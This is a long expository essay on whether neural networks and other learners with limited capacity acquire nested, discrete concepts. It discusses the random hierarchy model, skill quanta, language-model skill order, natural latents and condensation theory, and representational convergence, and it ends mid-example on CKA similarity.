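Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data with layers of hidden structure. The model starts with a single symbol and replaces it with a string of s symbols, picked at random from m equivalent strings, or synonyms. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels, which produces a final string of s^L symbols. No string can come from two different symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could recover the starting symbol from the final string. The hidden symbols stand for concepts such as "face", which is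 made up of eyes and a mouth, which are themselves made up of edges.

In the original version, a network is given the final string and must predict the top symbol, which is one of n classes. Deep networks needed about n·m^L examples. With three levels (L), strings of two symbols, eight classes (n) and eight synonyms for each symbol (m), they would need about 4,096 examples out of nearly 17 million possible strings. Networks with only two layers, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on a smaller hierarchy, succeeded only after training on a large fraction of all possible strings. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) has since proved that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, can learn such hierarchies efficiently, one level at a time.

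The classification task itself doesn't produce partial learners that have learned the lower levels of the hierarchy but not the higher ones. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks needed about the same amount of data to learn each level, so a network with too few examples learned very little of the hierarchy.

Networks learn in stages when the task is to predict a missing part of the data. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string from the others. Symbols close to the last one correlate with it more strongly than distant symbols do, because they descend with it from a nearby hidden symbol. With P examples and a vocabulary of v symbols, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/(v√P). The network can use only correlations that rise above this noise, which in a small data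 set are those with the nearest symbols. Strings that correlate with the last symbol in the same way are probably synonyms, so the network can treat them as one hidden symbol and start learning structure one level up.

The number of examples needed to reach level ℓ is

P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

With a vocabulary of 32, eight synonyms and strings of two symbols, learning the first level takes about 340 examples, the second about 22,000 and the third about 1.4 million. Each level needs m² = 64 times as much data as the one below it. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on data with these settings, and the error fell in steps at roughly the predicted amounts of data. They also tested how the internal representations of convolutional networks responded when strings were swapped for their synonyms. At about the predicted amount of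 data for each level, the relevant representations stopped responding to the swap, so these layers represented the hidden symbol rather than the particular string that stood for it.

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, found the same order in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Their formula agrees with the earlier one at the second level but requires less data above it. The data needed grows as v · m^(ℓ+1), so each level requires m times as much as the last. The derivation assumes the network can use the hidden symbols it has already found to find the next ones. Under both formulas, a learner with less data learns the lower levels of what a learner with more data learns.

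Networks trained on natural data show a similar progression. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on web text. After 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) it produced unrelated words, after a billion it produced plausible phrases but not coherent sentences, and after ten billion its text was coherent over longer stretches. Their image model matched real photographs first in local features such as texture, and later in overall composition. In Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, Cagnetta and Wyart found that the amount of training data a network could use grew as about the 2.8th power of the length of text it saw at once. These results support the view that networks learn local structure before global structure, but they don't establish that a network trained on more data keeps the particular concepts of one trained on less.

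Under the hierarchy model, a fair test for nesting has to compare whole networks. As a network learns, its upper layers stop distinguishing between synonyms, so a researcher who compared only the upper layers of a weak and a strong network would find details in the weak one that are missing from the strong one. The researcher might conclude that the two aren't nested, but the strong network may still represent those details in its lower layers.

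### Learning the most useful skills first

The other model orders what a network learns by how often it is useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on many skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. When the quanta are ranked by how often they help, the k-th one helps on a fraction of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive α. If α = 0.4, the tenth quantum helps about 25 times less often than the first.

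A network that learns efficiently should acquire the quanta in this order. After it has learned n of them, its error exceeds the lowest level it could ever reach by an amount proportional to n^−α. This would explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly with scale even if they learn each skill suddenly.

Parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and data both limit how many quanta a network can learn. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta. If a network needs τ relevant examples to learn a quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D examples is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, learning twice as many quanta takes twice as many parameters and about 2.6 times as much data.

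In this purest form of partial learning, every network has learned the first n items on one list, so any two networks are nested, and two with the same n are identical. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to networks short of both parameters and fresh data, and concludes that the two limits jointly determine n. A large network with little data should therefore know the same things as a small network with plenty of data if both have reached the same n, which researchers could test directly.

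The list depends on the training data, though. A network trained on court judgments and another trained on medical notes would rank their quanta differently, so what the weaker one learns need not be part of what the stronger one learns. The model predicts nesting only among learners that encounter the same things about equally often, which is a narrower group than the hypothesis is meant to cover.

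To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. Each puzzle asked whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. As they increased the data from 10,000 to 5 million examples, or the width of the network from 10 to 500 neurons, the networks solved more of the puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. The results were noisier when they varied the width. They had kept the network's random starting point fixed only in the experiments on data, so they suggest that the starting point may influence which quanta a network learns. If so, the order isn't quite fixed even on this data set, and two small networks of the same size could learn different puzzles.

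The results on real text are less clear. Michaud and colleagues also measured the error of the Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on individual tokens. For some tokens the error dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory predicts when a single quantum is responsible. For most tokens it fell at several sizes. We would see this if most predictions depend on many quanta, but also if the models' knowledge improves continuously and there are no quanta.

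Later work has questioned the order in which networks learn skills more than the idea that the skills are separate. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how error falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Networks seem to learn the rarer skills sooner than their frequency would suggest. A rival "Domino" model, in which one skill starts to develop as another finishes, fits the published figures for training steps better but fails in other respects. Other explanations of the order rely on dependencies, since a network may need some skills before it can learn others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists frequency, prerequisites and imbalance between tasks among the competing explanations. For the question of nesting, which explanation is right matters less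 than whether different learners learn skills in the same order.

### The order in which language models acquire skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models learn skills in a shared order, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested nine language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 copies of each model that its developers had saved during training and published. Each copy was tested on 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word, making it upper case or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING". A model counted as having acquired a skill at the first copy that passed a fixed level of accuracy.

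The models acquired the skills in similar orders. The rank correlation between pairs of models, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, extracting facts from a passage, logic and general knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. They mostly learned chained tasks after the component tasks. One of the nine models was trained on a mixture rich in code and another mainly on ordinary language, so the order doesn't seem to depend on fine details of the data.

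Even with a correlation of 0.81, two models typically disagree about the order of roughly one pair of tasks in five, assuming rankings without ties. The result also held only with fixed accuracy levels. When Liu and colleagues instead asked when each model came close to its own best performance on a task, the orders were no longer consistent. Part of the agreement may therefore arise because some tasks are hard for every model, so models reach high accuracy on them late or never. The tasks also measure only what models can do, so two models could learn to name capital cities at the same stage and still represent cities quite differently.

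Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a single distinction more closely. English speakers expect a recipient, such as "family", after "gave the money to the" and a place, such as "airport", after "walked to the". A language model could learn this verb by verb and generalise later, or separate the two classes of verb first and learn about individual verbs afterwards. Jian and Manning measured how far the predictions of 450 saved copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, differed between verbs of the same class and between verbs of different classes.

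The model distinguished verbs of giving from verbs of motion about 50 training steps before it distinguished any verbs within either class. For two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs within a class then continued to move apart until training ended at 400,000 steps, while the classes stayed distinct. A simple word-counting method applied to the same kind of text separated individual verbs before it separated the classes, so the data don't force the model's order.

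This is the same kind of nesting that the four points on a line produce, where a coarse distinction survives as finer ones develop inside it. The evidence is narrow, since it covers only the predictions of one small model (with three random starting points). But it is the right kind of evidence, because it comes from comparing learners close in capacity and checking that the early concept is still in use later.

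Some learning goes from the particular to the general. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral thesis on how people learn sequences, models a learner that first memorises recurring concrete chunks. It then groups chunks that appear in similar contexts into abstract categories, and builds larger chunks out of those. Wu finds that the model behaves much like people in such tasks. The random hierarchy model also works upwards from small parts, whereas GPT-2 small started with broad classes of verbs.

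Both directions are compatible with nesting, as long as learners keep what they learned first. But they lead to different predictions about what a weak learner will have learned. A weak learner of Wu's kind has learned particular phrases but lacks the category, while a weak learner of the other kind has the category but confuses its members. If learners went through the same material in different directions, a weak learner of one kind and a slightly stronger learner of the other would each have learned something the other hadn't.

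### Colour words as summaries of different sizes

Human languages are a natural experiment because they divide the same range of colours into different numbers of categories. Many, for example, have a single word for green and blue. In *Efficient Compression in Human Color Naming and Its Evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) applied the information bottleneck to colour words. They treated each language as a summary that balances the complexity of its vocabulary against how accurately a listener can recover the colour the speaker meant. Their data came from speakers of English and 110 World Color Survey languages, who had named 330 colour chips.

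The languages came close to the best balance the theory allows, and small changes in one parameter, the value placed on accuracy, accounted for much of the variation between them. As that parameter rises, the best vocabulary gains new categories in a series of jumps. A language with few colour words is therefore close to what an efficient language with more words would have looked like at an earlier stage.

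The path isn't a perfect tree, because the best categories have soft edges and the theory allows old ones to drift when new ones appear, as the beliefs did in Charvin and colleagues' random examples. The speakers also share the same kind of eyes, and the theory includes a model of how similar different colours look to people. Colour naming is therefore good evidence that limited capacity can produce nearly nested concepts among learners with the same senses, but weaker evidence that it can do so between a person and a neural network.

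### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers can also vary capacity while keeping everything else fixed, by training several sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same neural network. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes the network's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few entries. The autoencoders have the same environment and goal, but those with more entries have more capacity.

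*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared such dictionaries by moving entries from a larger one into a smaller one. Adding some entries improved the smaller dictionary's description of the network, so those entries carried information it had missed, as partial learning predicts. Other entries carried much the same information as entries the smaller dictionary already had, and could replace them.

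The larger dictionary seems to combine some of the smaller one's entries as well as add new ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to describe the entries of the first, and found that many broke down into simpler ones, which often resembled entries in a smaller dictionary. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

A small dictionary may describe Einstein with three general entries where a large one uses a single specific entry. Much of the information is the same, and someone could translate between the two descriptions, but the small dictionary's concepts are not simply a subset of the large one's. One learner's information can be contained in another's even when the two divide it into different units. Discreteness is a claim about units, so nested information is not enough to support it.

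These dictionaries are also descriptions of a network, not the network's own concepts. Because a dictionary is pushed to use few entries at a time, it tends to give a common combination its own entry, and a larger dictionary has room for more of these. The split into different units may therefore reflect the dictionary method more than the network.

### When learners choose from the same menu in a different order

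The clearest case against a fixed order comes from small networks that learned a problem in abstract algebra. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group composition. One such group is the set of all ways to rearrange five objects. For this group, the network receives two rearrangements and must give the result of doing one after the other.

A known method solves such problems by turning each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that doing one rearrangement after another becomes matrix multiplication. Each group has a finite set of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues analyzed the insides of the trained networks and found that they consistently used this method with representations from this set. But which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily between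 networks.

The first two claims about universality are supported here, since the networks draw on the same small body of information and it comes in discrete items. Nesting is not supported, because a network that has learned two items and a network that has learned three may have none in common. An observer who knew only that the weaker network lacked some of the stronger one's items might attribute this to partial learning, but would be wrong to expect the stronger network to have all the items the weaker one learned.

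The likely reason is that several concepts on the menu can do the same job. A network that has learned one of them gains little from learning another, and nothing in the task favours starting with any particular one, just as nothing favoured splitting the left pair of points before the right. The skills in Liu and colleagues' tests can't replace each other, because being able to copy a word doesn't help with naming the capital of France. If this explains the difference, weak learners should learn a part of what strong learners learn when concepts do separate jobs of unequal value, but not necessarily when several concepts would work equally well.

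## How much difference does "approximately" allow?

Two learners that choose different concepts from the same options may still need to have some information in common if both predict the world well. Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem that limits, in bits, how much of one learner's concept another learner can be missing. This limit makes "approximately" measurable in the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for learners that meet the theorem's conditions.

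### Natural latents

The theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be two well-separated regions of a gas, or one system at two different times. Each learner explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the learner's model that nobody observes directly. Alice and Bob may use entirely different latents, but they assign the same probability to every possible pair of observations.

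Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions. The mediation condition is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. The redundancy condition is that X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. The temperature of a gas nearly satisfies both. Given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one region reveals almost nothing about the molecules in a distant region, and measuring the temperature in either region gives nearly the same answer.

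Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A complete record of every molecule in the first region is a mediator, because it leaves nothing about that region to learn. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without looking at the gas. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains enough to explain everything the two parts have in common but nothing visible in only one of them.

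Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Real examples are nearly always approximate, so the size of the errors matters.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

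Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since either is a mediator. For Alice's concept to be contained in Bob's regardless of his choice, it must be readable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable, and suppose that someone knows Λ but is still unsure about Λ′. They could learn Λ′ by looking at X₁, because X₁ determines it. They would then also learn something new about X₂, because X₂ determines the same value of Λ′. But mediation means that X₁ gives no information about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ. So anyone who knows Λ must already know Λ′.

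The argument survives small errors. The mediation error is the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. Each part has its own redundancy error, which is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing that part. The errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The left side is the conditional entropy of Λ′ given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell state the bound slightly more loosely, as the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error.

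### Two thousand coin flips

Their worked example is a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times to get X₁, then another 1,000 times to get X₂. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, since the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often. It carries about 1 bit of information.

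The first batch of flips determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly determines the first batch's median, because a coin that gave mostly heads once will usually do so again unless it is very close to fair. After 1,000 flips, Carol knows the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction, so about 6% of possible coins leave her with roughly one bit of uncertainty about the median. Averaged over all possible coins, that is about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's published script gives 0.058 bits.

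Doubling this error gives a bound of about 0.12 bits, so the coin's bias must determine the median almost completely. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The true value is about 0.041 bits, so neither bound is very loose here.

### When the bound is uninformative

The information a learner lacks about Λ′ can't exceed the entropy of Λ′, so the bound excludes nothing once the errors add up to that entropy. For example, if each batch were a single flip, the second flip would match the first two times in three, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the second. Doubling that gives a bound of 1.84 bits, which excludes nothing because the variable holds only 1 bit.

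The bound also weakens as concepts become finer. Suppose the concept uses equal bands instead of the median, and records which band the first batch's share of heads falls into.

| Concept | Information it contains | Uncertainty after seeing only the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| Share of heads, in 10 bands | 3.3 bits | about 0.44 bits |
| Share of heads, in 100 bands | 6.6 bits | about 2.8 bits |

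Even with the errors counted separately, a mediator could in principle lack about 6% of the information in the median, 13% of the ten-band concept and 42% of the hundred-band concept. "Approximately the same" therefore guarantees much more about coarse concepts than about fine ones.

Nothing in the theorem favours the median over other coarse concepts. "More than 40% heads" and "more than 41% heads" are just as easy to read from either batch, and a mediator has to approximately determine all of them. The theorem therefore supports nesting among learners that predict well, but it doesn't establish discreteness.

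Wentworth and Lorell note that their proven error also grows with the number of observables, so the bound is poor when 1,000 rolls of a loaded die are treated as 1,000 separate observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each half gives nearly the same estimate of how the die is loaded, whereas a single roll gives very little information about it. In the discussion of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell confirmed that redundancy over any two of the observables is enough for the theorem, so a researcher can use the two that give the smallest errors. One observable is not enough, because the argument depends on two parts of the world agreeing.

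Redundancy requires each part to determine the variable almost exactly, but many useful concepts are noisy estimates. An older version of the theory allowed for noise but gave weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a noisy natural latent always implies the existence of a nearly exact one, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof and now describe the question as open.

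### Extending the bound to weaker learners

Because the theorem assumes equal predictions, it neither permits nor forbids the differences that limited capacity is supposed to explain.

A commenter on the paper said that a version of its theorems for approximate agreement would be useful. Even if Alice were much smarter than Bob, such a version would guarantee some mapping between their concepts wherever Bob's predictions were not much worse than hers. Wentworth and Lorell replied that their theorems are not always robust to approximate agreement, but that a version that measures information by the length of computer programs is robust.

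A partial extension is possible, however. The inequality below is not in Wentworth and Lorell's paper, but it follows from the theorem and the factorization transfer lemma in the appendix. According to the lemma, if a distribution Q has some independence structure exactly, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is at most δ bits, then P has the same structure with an error of at most δ bits.

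Let P be the correct probabilities for X₁ and X₂, which the stronger learner knows, and let Q be the weaker learner's model. Q includes a latent Λ, and under Q the two observations are independent given Λ. The weaker learner's predictive gap is the divergence between the two models' predictions:

δ = D(P[X₁, X₂] ‖ Q[X₁, X₂])

The weaker learner infers Λ from real observations by its own rule, Q[Λ | X₁, X₂], so the observations and the inferred latent have the joint distribution P[X₁, X₂] · Q[Λ | X₁, X₂]. The weaker learner's full model is Q[X₁, X₂] · Q[Λ | X₁, X₂]. The shared inference rule cancels when we compare the two distributions, so the divergence between them is exactly δ.

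The lemma now applies. The weaker learner's latent mediates perfectly under its own model, so it mediates in the real world with an error of at most δ. Putting this error into the theorem gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ δ + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

where Λ′ is any concept that is redundant in the real world. A learner can lack at most as much of the concept as its predictive gap, plus the redundancy errors.

For the coin, suppose a learner's predictions about all 2,000 flips are worse than the correct ones by 0.1 bits in total. With the looser form of the redundancy error, the learner can lack at most 0.1 + 0.12, or about 0.22, bits of information about the median. Counting the errors separately lowers this limit to about 0.16 bits. Either way, a learner this accurate has most of the concept, so limited capacity could not explain the concept's absence.

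If a learner knows how each batch behaves by itself but treats the two as unrelated, its gap is the mutual information between the batches. The number of heads in a batch has an entropy of about 10 bits, and seeing the other batch reduces this to about 6.1 bits, so the gap is about 3.9 bits. That is far more than the 1 bit in the median, so the bound excludes nothing. It should exclude nothing here, because such a learner needs no latent and can lack the median entirely.

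### Predictive performance and size

The inequality does not depend on the learner's size. If a billion-parameter network and a tiny network predict equally badly, the inequality allows both to lack the concept to the same extent. So to evaluate a claim that a concept is missing because of limited capacity, we need the predictive gap rather than the parameter count.

Capacity still limits how small the gap can be. Suppose a learner reads the first batch, keeps b bits of memory, and predicts the second batch from that memory alone. The memory can hold at most b of the 3.9 bits that the batches share, so the gap is at least 3.9 − b. Getting within 0.1 bits of the best predictions therefore takes at least 3.8 bits of memory. Even much more memory doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the learner might not use it well.

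When their gaps are large, two learners can hold unrelated concepts. Suppose each has a single bit of memory. One remembers which side came up more often in the first batch, and the other remembers whether the share of heads was between a quarter and three quarters, which separates roughly balanced coins from lopsided ones. If each predicts the second batch as well as its memory allows, their gaps are about 2.9 and 3.0 bits. Their concepts have essentially zero mutual information, because a lopsided coin is as likely to favour heads as tails. Both concepts are redundant, so any learner that closes most of its gap has to acquire most of both.

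Many neural networks have a latent of the required kind by construction. If a network reads X₁ and then predicts X₂ from its internal state, that state is an exact mediator under the network's own model, because X₁ can affect the prediction only through the state. This is almost uninformative if the state is large enough to hold a copy of X₁, since a copy contains every concept that X₁ determines. The result is more interesting when the state is small. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth somewhere between their inputs and their predictions will often represent natural latents at that point, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator.

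The gap is also a total over everything in X₁ and X₂, which makes it hard to keep small. The 2,000 flips have an entropy of about 1,450 bits. If a learner's predictions are worse by 0.9 bits in total, that is less than 0.1% of the entropy, but with the looser redundancy error it already makes the bound on the median useless.

Language models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a model's predictions fall short of the correct ones by 0.01 bits per word, its gap over two passages totaling a thousand words is 10 bits. That is enough information to pick out one topic from a thousand, so the model could satisfy the bound without representing the topic at all. With two 25-word passages, the gap is only half a bit, and the bound becomes informative if 25 words are enough to reveal the topic. But shortening the passages also increases the redundancy errors, so the best length lies somewhere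 in between.

### A small gap between very different models

The extension requires the latent to be an exact mediator under the learner's own model. A counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that this requirement can't safely be relaxed to "almost exact".

In the example, a communication channel takes in a random million-bit message and produces an output of the same length. The output equals the message if the channel works, and is random and unrelated to the message if the channel is broken. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and the other that it is broken, but each leaves a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ that the other is right. The divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits in either direction, since 50 bits of evidence would turn one agent's view into the other's.

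For the agent who trusts the channel, the message is very nearly a natural latent. The agent who thinks the channel is broken sees almost no connection between input and output, so for them a latent containing no information is very nearly natural. Both errors are around a billionth of a bit. The agents' predictions differ by 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Suppose the channel really works. The sceptical agent has a predictive gap of 50 bits but lacks a million bits of the concept, far more than the inequality would allow. The inequality doesn't apply because the sceptic's empty latent mediates only approximately. An exact mediator would have to record whether the channel works and, if it does, the message. On seeing an output identical to the input, the sceptic would conclude that the channel works and fill in the message, and would then lack almost nothing. If the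 sceptic gave the channel no chance of working, an empty latent would be an exact mediator, but the predictive gap would be about a million bits. The inequality holds in both cases with an exact mediator.

Commenters on the counterexample questioned whether it describes a real problem. One argued that a little evidence should sometimes change a learner's concepts completely, as when a short paper settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would, as people seem to, keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and track how likely each one was, which amounts to using the exact mediator.

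*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial repair, which constructs a different approximate natural latent for each agent by resampling (redrawing each part of the observations at random given the rest). In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the observations. A later addition proves a weak general bound of this kind, which grows with the number of variables.

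A researcher who finds a variable inside a trained network can usually show only that it mediates approximately. The inequality holds for the network's complete internal state, but may fail for a single feature within it.

### Condensation

Natural latents describe one concept at a time, shared by every part of the world under consideration, but most learners have many concepts that apply to different things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers systems of concepts and includes a theorem that any two sufficiently good systems roughly agree.

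*Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The clerk wants to carry as little text as possible, but doesn't need to save shelf space or limit the work of reading and calculating.

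Ordinary compression would organize the desk poorly, because the clerk would have to fetch and unpack the whole archive to answer any question. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts this with condensation, which sorts information into separate droplets so that someone can answer a typical question from a small part of it.

Suppose three weather stations report yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false and independent of the rest. All three report whether a front has arrived. Stations A and B, which share a valley, also report whether the valley has fog. Each station also reports whether its own rain gauge is wet. The best arrangement has a "front" notebook with all three tags, a "fog" notebook tagged A and B, and a rain notebook for each station. The clerk needs 4 bits to answer a visitor who asks about A and B: one for the front, one for the fog and one for each of the two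 rain gauges. This is the joint entropy of the two reports, so no arrangement could use fewer bits.

If the clerk instead copies the fog into separate notebooks for A and B, the clerk has to fetch 5 bits for the same visitor, because the fog is in both notebooks. If the clerk files the fog with the front, a visitor who asks only about station C requires 3 bits instead of 2. A system of notebooks is a perfect condensation if it achieves the minimum for every possible set of questions. The probabilistic version of the theory replaces notebooks with latent variables and length with entropy.

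In condensation, a learner can have all the information and still lack a concept because it organizes that information badly. The clerk who copies the fog knows every fact in the reports but has no single item that stands for fog in the valley, and so has to do extra work whenever somebody asks about both stations. The predictive-gap inequality instead covers learners that lack information.

Eisenstat proves that if two learners perfectly condense the same answers, their notebooks agree in groups. When any notebook is grouped with all those that have its tags and more, each learner's version of the group determines the other's. The individual notebooks need not match. Another clerk's valley notebook might record whether the fog and the front are both present or both absent, as opposed to only one being present. This works just as well, because the clerk always fetches the front notebook along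 with it and can work out the fog. Yet the two clerks' valley notebooks, compared alone, have zero mutual information. A researcher who looked for matching concepts one by one would find no match between the valley notebooks, although the two systems are equivalent.

Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper extends this to imperfect systems. It limits how uncertain someone could be about part of one learner's system if they knew a suitable part of the other's. The second part may have to be slightly larger than the first, because some information can end up in neighbouring notebooks. The limit is a sum of two kinds of error, which measure how far the answers fail to determine the notebooks and how far the notebooks depend on each other in ways that the tags don't explain. If both systems come within ε bits of the minimum for every set of questions, each error is at most about ε, and the limit is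 a multiple of ε that depends on how many overlapping notebooks have to be separated.

Learners far from the best possible score can therefore organize the same facts very differently. Closeness to that score prevents this, as a small predictive gap does for natural latents. A natural latent is roughly the special case in which one notebook has all the tags and each of the others has only one.

Sometimes no system gets close, even with unlimited capacity. If we toss two fair coins and use a third variable to record whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two of them. But any two also determine the third, so the joint entropy of all three is only 2 bits, while a system that is perfect for every smaller set of questions has to fetch 3 bits. We can then conclude little from the theorem about whether different learners will agree.

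*Condensation* also points out that the rules of the information desk are somewhat artificial. If clerks could choose notebooks freely for each question, they would do best to store a separate compressed answer for every question, with no shared concepts. Penalizing the use of shelf space would bring back the incentive to share, but if shelf space were all that mattered, they would compress everything into one unreadable block. Useful concepts may therefore depend on a learner having limits on both storage and retrieval, which is another way the kind of limit matters as well as its size.

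### Information that a learner cannot extract

Neither theory accounts for the work of extracting a concept, and neither does conditional entropy. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The hard-to-reverse functions that cryptographers use show how much this can matter. One kind, the one-way permutation, rearranges a set of numbers so that every output comes from exactly one input. For example, raising 3 to the powers 1 to 6 and taking the remainder after dividing by 7 gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, with each number appearing once. With six numbers, anyone can reverse the function by checking the list. With a well-chosen prime number of several hundred digits in place of 7, a computer can still calculate the output in a few thousand multiplications, but nobody knows a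 practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the input. Nobody has proved that there isn't one.

Suppose Alice picks a secret number x, applies such a function to get y, and prints y on two separate pages. Bob reads one page and predicts the other perfectly, so his predictive gap is zero. Since y determines x, so does each page, and x satisfies both conditions for a natural latent. By every measure in the theorem, Bob has Alice's concept in full, but he could not state x or use it for anything in a reasonable amount of time.

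A limit on computation can therefore leave a learner without a usable concept even when its predictions are perfect and the bound allows no difference. This happens only when the predictions don't require the concept in its usable form. If Alice had printed x on both pages and Bob had remembered only y, he could not have written out the second page, because predicting its digits correctly one after another would amount to reversing the function. His limited computation would then cause a predictive gap.

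## Do representations diverge less as models grow?

If two learners differ because neither has room for everything useful, they should agree more as both gain capacity. This is the easiest consequence of the capacity explanation to check, because researchers can measure how similar two networks' representations are without first identifying the concepts in either, and can do so for hundreds of pairs of published models. Agreement needn't rise with every increase in capacity, as the three-feature example showed, and a learner with no use for a feature may never learn it. But if large models from many sources were no more alike than small ones, limited capacity would be a poor explanation of why the small ones differ.

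### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, so an image model and a language model that are both good enough should come to organise events in the same way.

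The argument from capacity assumes that one representation is best for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it and will instead learn an approximation that depends on the network's design. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best representation. Bigger models should therefore be more likely to share a representation.

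Extra capacity also gives a network more ways to fit the same data, so a model with a billion parameters could learn a needlessly complicated fit that other models don't share. Huh and colleagues answer that training favours simple fits, and more strongly in larger networks. They add that fewer representations do well on many tasks than on a few, so models trained on many tasks have less freedom to differ.

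"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that two models will agree only as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of each model allow, which is close to the idea of partial learning. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a picture can't convey a belief in free speech. But the hypothesis concerns whole representations, not separate concepts. Networks could converge on one representation without any discrete concepts, and they could share a set of discrete concepts but weight them so differently that their representations look unalike.

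### Two measures of similarity

A network represents each item as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in space. Positions in two networks can't be compared directly because their axes mean different things. Most of the research instead compares the pattern of distances among the same items, using one of two measures.

The first is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item, we find its k nearest neighbours in each network and count what share of them the two networks have in common, then average over all the items. The second is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the whole pattern at once. We make a table for each network of how similar every pair of items is, subtract the averages to get centred tables K and L, and calculate

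CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ · ⟨L, L⟩)

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding up the results. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

Suppose two networks each place six items on a line:

| Network | Apple | Pear | Bus | Car | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

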